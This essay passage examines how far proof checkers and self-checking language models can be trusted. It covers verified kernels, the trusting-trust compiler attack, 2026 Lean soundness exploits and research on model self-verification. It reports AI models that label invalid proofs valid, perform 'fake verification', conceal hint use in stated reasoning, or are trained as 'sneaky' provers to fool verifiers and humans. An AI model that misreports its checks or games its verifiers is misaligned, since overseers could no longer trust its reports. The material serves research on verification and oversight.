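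Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved, in a prover called HOL4, that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp implements it. They combined this with a proof about the machine code that runs the Lisp program, showing that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that code. HOL4 can prove this because its logic is much stronger than Milawa's. One still has to trust HOL4, the operating system, and that the physical processor matches its formal description.

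Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell built Candle (2022), a version of HOL Light with a similar guarantee. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 and HOL Light have nearly the same logic, so HOL4 cannot prove this without an extra assumption. The theorem assumes that a rich enough universe of sets exists, which serves the same purpose as Harrison's extra axiom. The proof also covers the compiler used to build Candle, so users don't have to trust that compiler. They still have to trust HOL4, the software that runs HOL4, and the description of the processor.

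The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) uses the prover Rocq (formerly Coq) to verify a checker for Rocq itself. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues explained that this was needed because people had found an average of one critical bug in Coq every year. They proved that their checker accepts a term only if it has the claimed type under Rocq's rules. The first version left out some features, such as the module system.

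MetaRocq's proof assumes normalisation, the claim that every well-typed term has a normal form. The checker has to compute terms to compare them, and Rocq accepts only programs that always finish, so the proof needs normalisation to show that the checker does. But normalisation would imply consistency, as in Martin-Löf's 1971 article, so Rocq, if it is consistent, cannot prove normalisation for all of its own rules. The assumption is substantial, since Martin-Löf's proof of normalisation for his own theory was wrong. MetaRocq's users also rely on the existing Rocq kernel to check the proof, and on the software that turns the verified checker into a running program.

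*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean itself. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel, which is written in C++. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro reports only initial steps towards proving the checker correct, namely a formal description of Lean's type theory and a statement of how the program relates to it. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof that Lean's rules are consistent if set theory is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that they exist.

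A proof that a checker is correct looks circular if the same checker has to accept it. The circle does less harm here than in Haack's defence of modus morons, because someone who tries in good faith to verify a faulty checker will usually get stuck at the faulty line. They could finish the proof only by accidentally exploiting the fault they had overlooked. But a prover trying to get the proof accepted could exploit the fault deliberately, so a self-verified checker protects well against honest mistakes but poorly against an adversary. Checking the proof with a different program improves protection against both.

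### Compilers and hardware

A proof about a kernel's source code applies to the machine code only if the compiler translates the source correctly. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described an attack that exploits this dependence. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, and inserts the same alteration whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source code of both programs, and each newly built compiler will still contain the attack.

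A compiler like this could make a proof checker accept one chosen false theorem, however carefully people had read the kernel. Candle is less exposed than most checkers because the theorem proved about it covers its machine code. But that proof was done in HOL4, running on software that an ordinary compiler had built. Another defence, from David A. Wheeler, is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output bit by bit with the original compiler's binary. An attack would go unnoticed only if it were present in both compilers.

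The same idea applies to proof checking, where several independent kernels can check the same proof. In a June presentation, Lean's developers (2026) list the C++ kernel, two written in Rust (nanoda and nanobruijn) and Lean4Lean. They also run a public site where anyone can submit another kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. Running the kernels on different computers also guards against faulty hardware.

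The value of a second kernel depends on how much it differs from the first. Carneiro derived Lean4Lean directly from the C++ code, and according to Lean's page on the program, it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original. Even separately written kernels may share a compiler component. For example, Rust's compiler and Clang, a common C++ compiler, both build on a toolkit called LLVM.

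Every checker requires some trust, so this regress of checkers ends when people are willing to make the remaining assumptions, for example that two unrelated programs on two machines have not both failed on the same proof.

### False proofs that passed

In the summer of 2026, people used AI systems to find several flaws in Lean. The easiest one to detect was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes this flaw, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It was in a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned the empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original text.

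Lean lets a proof use the results of compiled code. The researchers could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and from this contradiction they "proved" Fermat's last theorem. Lean's editor displayed two blue check marks, its usual sign of success. But a command that lists a theorem's axioms showed that the proof relied on an axiom that should not have been there, which states that the compiled code gave the right result.

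Lean's manual recommends checking the list of axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary theorem should use at most three standard axioms. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean treats each missing step, marked "sorry", as an axiom.

Other attacks leave no such trace. On 22 July, the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. A tool called comparator was unaffected. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, users put the theorem they want in one file, the prover's solution in another, and the list of permitted axioms in a third. The third file can also set comparator to run nanoda as a second kernel, though the sample configuration leaves this off. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*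 describes a similar tool, one version of which can check the claimed solutions to competition problems from DeepSeek Prover V2, a 2025 model.

Three days later, Kumar, one of Candle's authors, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI help. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that, according to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you keep halving a number N when it is even and replacing it with 3N + 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

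skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reposts long extracts from the developers' account of what happened. Lean users can define new types of data, and a definition may place the new type inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaced such inner parts with auxiliary types of its own. If an inner part had an argument that its data never used, the argument disappeared before the kernel had checked it. The effect was like skipping step 3 above for one carefully chosen expression.

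Nanoda did inspect that expression, but an unrelated bug meant it failed to check one name inside it. The disproof exploited both bugs by hiding something in the expression the official kernel never checked, in a form that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's author had fixed the nanoda bug only a week before the kernel bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

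The usual precautions would not have caught this. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, the attack worked at the kernel's strictest setting and produced a proof of falsehood that used no axioms. The Lean developers confirmed that it also worked against comparator. Lean4Lean had the same bug because its code for these definitions came from the official kernel.

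The bug had little effect on existing mathematics. Lean's normal interface rejects the bad expression, so an author could trigger the bug only by writing a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel. The developers published a fix within an hour of the report and keep the exploit as a public test for all kernels.

The case also supports using more than one kernel. The developers point out that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But the case weakens the usual reason for trusting a second kernel, that two unrelated bugs are unlikely to affect the same proof. This is true of proofs that people write in good faith, but someone who knows about both bugs can build a proof that triggers both, as happened here.

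Lean's manual sorts untrustworthy code by how far its author would go to deceive. The worst category, malicious code, "includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs". This classification is sensible even for a model that doesn't intend to deceive, because training on the checker's verdict can make it behave as if it did.

### Proofs by question and answer

A program can sometimes check a claim without reading a complete proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover whose computing power may be unlimited, then decides whether to accept the claim.

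Suppose you cannot tell red from green, and a friend claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. You hold them behind your back, secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and show them again. Your friend then says whether you swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, you can be confident that the colours differ even though you can't see the difference yourself.

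Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Adi Shamir later proved that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the program would take an astronomical amount of time. So M's assistant could in principle convince M of the result of a calculation too long for M to repeat, though the assistant might need enormous computing power to answer M's questions. M would not need the soundness scheme, because the protocol's guarantee is an ordinary theorem that S can prove. But M would have to accept a small chance of error, and the method covers only finite calculations, not statements about all lists.

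Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this to machine learning. They point out that a model's average score does not tell a user whether its answer to her particular question is right. They want the model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier, which people write by hand for one kind of problem. The verifier must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always convinces the verifier of the correct answer.
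- Soundness: if an answer is wrong, no prover can make the verifier accept it with a probability above s.

Soundness means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. This holds for every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. A person has to prove this about the verifier beforehand. By contrast, the model's ability to prove its answers is only an average over questions. If the verifier accepts the model's answers to typical questions with probability β, then at least a fraction β − s of those answers are correct.

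Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 12, a model supplies the numbers 1 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 12, and that 1 × 30 + (−2) × 12 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 12 also divides this sum, so none exceeds 6. If the model claimed 3 instead, no proof would work, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 12 is a multiple of 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0.

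The experiments used small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own proofs and learns only from the accepted ones, so it must already produce some proofs that the verifier accepts. In a third method, the training transcripts also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two multipliers by repeated division.

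| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model is slightly less accurate than the first but much more useful to someone who needs to rely on a particular answer, because any answer the verifier accepts is right. The verifier also rejected right answers for 2.6 per cent of the test pairs. Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, against 100,000 for the other methods. The models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than their training transcripts contained, so they had not just learned to copy out the algorithm.

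The experiment is small, and computers have always had a fast method for this problem. Each new kind of question also needs its own model and verifier. The experiment is valuable because it separates the verifier's guarantee, which does not depend on training, from the model's success rate, which depends on it.

The training method has had more influence than the guarantee. Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, is a version of their verifier feedback. But developers normally use the verifier only during training, so a user who later receives an answer without a proof can rely only on the model's average score.

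Later work mostly changes the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, which extends the method to problems for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but no theorem guarantees that the learned verifier will resist every prover. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who may make mistakes while reviewing a model's answer. The paper examines whether each earlier guarantee limits false acceptance for every strategy the prover might use, or only the average error over a set of tasks. This distinction matters because a bound on average error gives little assurance against a prover that chooses its strategy to fit the verifier's weaknesses.

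Other researchers keep the verifier's guarantee and look for protocols that need less computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes doubly-efficient interactive proofs for AI safety, in which the honest prover also needs only a reasonable amount of computing time. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that determines whether a hardware or software design meets its specification.

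### How mathematicians check AI-found proofs

AI companies now release mathematical results faster than referees can read them, often with Lean proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. That goes slightly too far, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture contained no "sorry" either. Readers would also want to see the list of axioms and the result of checking the proofs with an up-to-date second kernel.

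OpenAI had a complete Lean version of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem when it announced the solution in September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

The release of 6 October was much larger and less uniform. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That percentage does not apply to all 722 manuscripts, many of which contain alternative proofs or consequences. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof.

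OpenAI does not claim the same certainty for the rest. It acknowledges that the level of verification varies, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes, and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. It has promised quick corrections. It will also publish more Lean versions as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

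The corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others, which left 719 in the collection. These seventeen are about 2 per cent of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts. Specialists still need to read the arguments for results without a Lean proof. Even researchers who study formal verification often check proofs this way. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) discloses that Claude Fable 5.1 helped to write proofs for two appendices, and that its authors verified and refined those proofs themselves.

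A Lean proof also does not show how a model found the result. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A kernel cannot check OpenAI's claim, because its output is the same whether the model found the proof on the first attempt or the thousandth.

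## Language models that check their own reasoning

Most of the main results in OpenAI's October release have no Lean proof, only arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which a kernel cannot check. A language model can read such an argument and judge whether it is correct, and developers often use the model that wrote it. M's designers could likewise have a model write a page of English arguing for A0, then reread it and report any mistakes. If it reports none, how much should that raise the designers' confidence, given that the same training produced both the argument and the check?

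### What a pass is worth

Suppose a solver is right 70 per cent of the time and a checker passes 95 per cent of right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 665 of those pass. How reliable a pass is depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers also pass.

- If it passes 10 per cent of them, 30 wrong answers get through. Of the 695 answers that pass, 665 are right, so a pass raises confidence from 70 per cent to about 96 per cent.
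- If it shares the solver's errors and passes 80 per cent of them, 240 get through. Of the 905 answers that pass, 665 are right, so a pass raises confidence only to about 73 per cent.

The checker that shares the solver's errors approves right answers as often as the other checker, but it also approves most wrong ones, so its approval is little evidence that an answer is right. Its rejections are more informative. It rejects 35 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the probability that a rejected answer is right falls to about 37 per cent.

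Repeating the check may not help, because the model may miss the same mistakes each time. If a model gives 300 wrong answers and misses 80 per cent of them when it checks, it passes 240. If each check had an independent 80 per cent chance of missing a given mistake, ten checks would all miss it only about 11 per cent of the time. But if those 240 are mistakes the model never detects, the tenth check passes the same wrong answers as the first.

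When a model's answers and checks come from the same training, a high pass rate on wrong answers is more likely, but the shared training doesn't determine the rate. Haack objected to rule-circular arguments because they can also support bad rules. When a model checks its own answers, we can measure how often wrong ones pass, provided we have an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

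In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) turn this calculation into a measure called verifier gain, the proportion of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. In the example, the gain is about 26 percentage points for the checker that passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and 3.5 for the one that passes 80 per cent. They also let solvers retry each problem up to ten times until a verifier accepted an answer. Across 144 pairs of models, the improvement in accuracy closely followed the predicted gain.

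### Early experiments on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review.

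Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5 per cent with this help, but without it the models too often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models failed because they could not judge whether their reasoning was correct.

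*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers an ordinary program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must get different colours. Blocksworld requires a plan to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording. The study compared a single attempt by GPT-4 with a loop in which GPT-4 criticised its own answers. It also tested asking the same question up to 25 times until an external program accepted an answer.

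| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | External program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 14% |

The external program gave GPT-4 no feedback in this version, so the gains came from many guesses and a reliable way to pick out the right one.

Stechly and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 accepted right and wrong solutions to two kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, it accepted 816 of 1,029 right solutions and 320 of 3,071 wrong ones. Of the solutions it accepted, 72 per cent were right, compared with 25 per cent of the whole set. In graph colouring, it accepted 5 of 118 right solutions and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Only 17 per cent of the accepted solutions were right, compared with 24 per cent of the whole set, so GPT-4's acceptance of a graph colouring was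 no evidence that it was right.

Newer models often check their work before they give a first answer. Lu and colleagues searched outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from the DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate round of checking may therefore find fewer errors. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier analyses found most of this checking to be "fake verification", which looks like a check but has little effect on the final answer.

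### Is checking easier than solving?

Self-checking can improve a model's answers only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. A gap is likely on some problems because their answers are easier to check than to find. For example, solving a large Sudoku may take a very long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking along its rows, columns and boxes.

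Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Verification helped most with Sudoku, logical puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, and with multiplying matrices, where checking the result offered no shortcut. *The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the result for factual questions. In experiments with invented facts, it found a robust gap between checking and answering, but only for a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

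A language model may not follow a quick method of checking even when one exists. Checking a graph colouring is trivial, yet GPT-4 rejected 96 per cent of correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues argue that a problem's computational complexity is largely irrelevant to a model that works by something like approximate retrieval.

Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it a better checker. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for right answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. They then had all the models judge solutions from a different model.

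| Size of model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models that learned only to check also solved about as many problems as the models that learned to solve, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text. These results suggest that solving and checking are partly separate skills, which is encouraging for self-checking. However, a program decided whether to reward each of the model's verdicts by comparing the answer it had checked with a reference answer. The checkers improved because training gave them information from outside the model.

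### Bias and shared errors

Lu and colleagues compared how much it helped to have models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Checking answers from other families helped most, and self-checking helped least. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Training Qwen3 to reason greatly improved its problem-solving, but reduced the gain from checking its own answers and increased the gain from checking those of other families.

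The obvious explanation for this pattern is that models are biased towards their own reasoning. Even when the solver and verifier came from different model families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers if the solver's texts resembled its own. But part of the pattern could arise without bias. If a solver already checks its work and corrects the mistakes it finds, the remaining mistakes are the ones its check misses. A second check of the same kind would miss them too, even if the first had been very useful.

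Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder for any checker to detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports experiments in which the same OpenAI model checked answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The stronger solvers' errors were subtler and harder to catch, whether or not the solver and verifier tended to make the same mistakes. A checker can therefore pass many wrong answers even when it does not share the solver's errors.

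*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates a judge model's bias towards its own answers from the difficulty of the question by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge is only unsure about the question, it should prefer the substitute about as often as its own answer. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent preference for a model's own answers. In half of the experiments that had reported a preference, the result was no longer statistically significant.

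Some evidence still suggests that models have a problem with their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, verifiers preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. This would be expected if a model misreads an image and then misreads it again during the check. A general preference for its own output would favour its right answers just as much. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model accepts a program-verified correction to its own draft less often than a fresh model does, and found a weak effect or none.

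Shared misunderstandings are therefore probably a bigger danger than favouritism. Not telling the checker who wrote an argument might remove favouritism, but it would not give the model knowledge it lacks.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and find faults in them. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often wrote invalid proofs and labelled them valid.

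1. **The verifier.** Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems. A complete proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score. The closer its score was to the mathematicians', the higher its reward.
2. **The check on the verifier.** A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Its judgement then became part of the verifier's reward.
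3. **The prover.** The prover started as a copy of the trained verifier. It earned rewards for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly and for evaluating those proofs accurately. The proof counted for 76 per cent of the reward and the self-evaluation for 24 per cent, so pointing out a fault in a flawed proof paid better than calling the proof complete.

The self-evaluation was necessary because an earlier prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

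As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and people could not label enough new proofs. The researchers instead ran the verifier many times on each proof and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got a low score, and one with no confirmed faults got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

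The method becomes circular here in a way that could do harm. If the verifier and the meta-verifier both miss a certain kind of mistake, a proof containing it gets a 1 however many checks are run, and the next verifier learns to accept such proofs. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, which is evidence from outside the circle.

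For the hardest competition problems, the final model began with 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the proofs found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own work.

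These are strong results for a self-checking model, although they cover only 24 problems, including six from the China Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's measurements of how proofs improve through revision are weaker evidence, because the final verifier graded those proofs and could not detect an error it shares with the prover.

Models without such training can be poor judges of proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on valid and invalid proofs and examined the reasons for their verdicts. Two models, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, scored above 95 per cent on valid proofs but only 32.0 and 30.7 per cent on invalid ones. They resemble the checker in the example that shares the solver's errors, though a model can miss errors this often no matter who wrote the proof.

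How reliably a language model checks a proof depends on the procedure as well as the model. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), standard checks with GPT-5.4 passed some invalid research proofs and rejected some valid ones over pedantic points. Having the model check one sentence at a time did not solve this. An agent that verified each step and had to confirm any suspected flaw found the fatal error in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. The sample is small, but it shows that a better procedure can succeed where a simple check fails.

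A checker can also do well because someone gives it the answer. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on theorems from theoretical computer science. Its checking method runs Gemini 3.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, four times and accepts a proof if at least three runs approve it. This method was more than 90 per cent accurate on proofs that experts had labelled, but it gives the model the published proof, which does not exist for a new theorem.

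### Training proofs to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the prover to write arguments that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful provers became more accurate.

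They also tested whether people under time pressure could judge the solutions. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Adversarial training made the verifier more robust but also taught the sneaky prover to mislead human readers.

Training a model to write clearly can reduce its accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the model that solves the problems unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves human studies of the improvement to later work.

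### A proof and an account of how the model reasoned

Whether a proof is valid does not depend on how the model found it, so a model can guess that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 12 and then prove it. But if the model also prints, "I divided 30 by 12 and then divided 12 by the remainder," that is a claim about what the model did, and it can be false even though the described method does give 6.

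Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches what produced the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. In another, 12 open models scored between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent for faithfulness. In a third, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

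"I have checked every step" is also a claim about what the model did. The model may produce this sentence because such sentences often follow proofs, whether or not it checked anything. The claim deserves only as much confidence as the model's measured record supports, however thorough or confident it sounds.

Unlike a pass, a reported fault can be tied to a particular line of the argument, which the designers can then check. If a model claims that line 5 divides by zero, they can look at line 5 without trusting the model or knowing how it found the fault. Judging a reported fault also takes less work than searching a whole proof for one, which helps to explain why meta-verification is easier than verification.

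### The case for self-checking and the case against

Supporters of self-checking can point out that a model that drops a minus sign in one attempt may keep it in the next. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Even separate sessions of the same model shared only 52.2 per cent of their findings, so a second review often found something new.

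A second review may find more errors if a different model does it. In the same experiment, two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair of reviews did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

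Different models also share errors. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both gave a wrong answer, they gave the same one about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistaken verdicts of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks.

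Two judges can have a low overlap in their mistakes without being independent. If each made mistakes on 20 per cent of the cases, independently of the other, both would be wrong on about 11 per cent of the cases that at least one got wrong. An overlap of 16 per cent would then be more than chance predicts. Still, judges with this much overlap could catch many of each other's mistakes.

Critics object that repeated attempts remove only careless mistakes. A model that has learned a false theorem will rely on it both when writing the proof and when checking it. The model can also influence what gets checked. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a verifier that had passed all 42 of its own test cases failed in use because the model being checked had given it the wrong subproblems. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) concludes that "verification must come from a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement".

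That conclusion is too strong if it means that self-checks provide no evidence, since the checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 agreed well with the mathematicians' grades. It is reasonable as a rule for high-stakes decisions in areas where nobody has measured how often the checker passes wrong answers.

Several tests would help to settle the dispute. Researchers could compare how often a model passes its own wrong answers with how often it passes equally difficult wrong answers from other models. If the two rates are the same, self-checking has no special defect and the model may simply be a weak checker. Researchers could also have the model repeat the check many times. If the number of undetected mistakes keeps falling, the checks are partly independent, but if it soon stops falling, the model probably cannot detect the mistakes that remain. For a model that learns from its own labels, researchers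 would need to test whether it accepts more wrong proofs after each round of training.

These tests should use mistakes that the model made itself. Song's experiment used planted errors, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a benchmark that inserts errors into correct proofs. Inserting errors is a good way to compare models with human graders, and the graders' agreement with each other was higher than any tested model's performance. But a model that notices errors it did not make may still miss its own.

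False statements offer a better source. Paparas and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a test made by turning true theorems into plausible false statements. Leading models tried to prove 29 to 70 per cent of these statements. M's designers could similarly give a model various sorting programs they know are faulty and ask it to argue that the programs work. They could then use the proportion of these arguments that pass the model's own check to decide how much weight to give its approval of A0.

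## Where the premises come from and whether they fit the world

However carefully M's designers check its proof of A0, they learn only that A0 follows from the premises. M may still install a program that doesn't work if one of the axioms is false, like "13 is divisible by 4" in the altered toy system, if the formal sentence A0 doesn't express what the designers had in mind, or if the axioms describe a different computer from the one that will run the program.

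### A correct proof of a useless statement

Suppose the designers write A0 as "for every list, the new program's output is in order", where a list is in order if no entry is greater than the one after it. Someone submits a program that returns the empty list whatever the input. M proves:

1. For every list, the program's output is the empty list. (from the code)
2. The empty list has no entry that is greater than the one after it. (it has no entries)
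3. So for every list, the program's output is in order. (from 1 and 2)

Every kernel will rightly accept this proof. No axiom is false and the description of the program is accurate, but the designers forgot to require that the output contain the entries of the input.

The obvious repairs can fail too. If A0 also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros passes. If A0 instead requires the same values to appear in both, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 passes. The designers have to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. People rarely say this when they ask for a sorted list, because they take it for granted.

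### Why anyone accepts an axiom

A doubter can ask M to prove an axiom, but a proof that does more than restate the axiom will need other axioms. Weaver notes that the classical picture of proof includes no general account of how to choose them. He adds that if we don't recognise a system as sound, its formal proofs can't function as genuine proofs for us.

The traditional answer is that some axioms are self-evident, so anyone who understands them can see they are true. "Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged" is a good candidate. But people have found false principles self-evident too. Many mathematicians once thought it obvious that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell applied this principle to the condition "is not a member of itself". The resulting set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Martin-Löf's V ∈ V likewise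 seemed natural to him.

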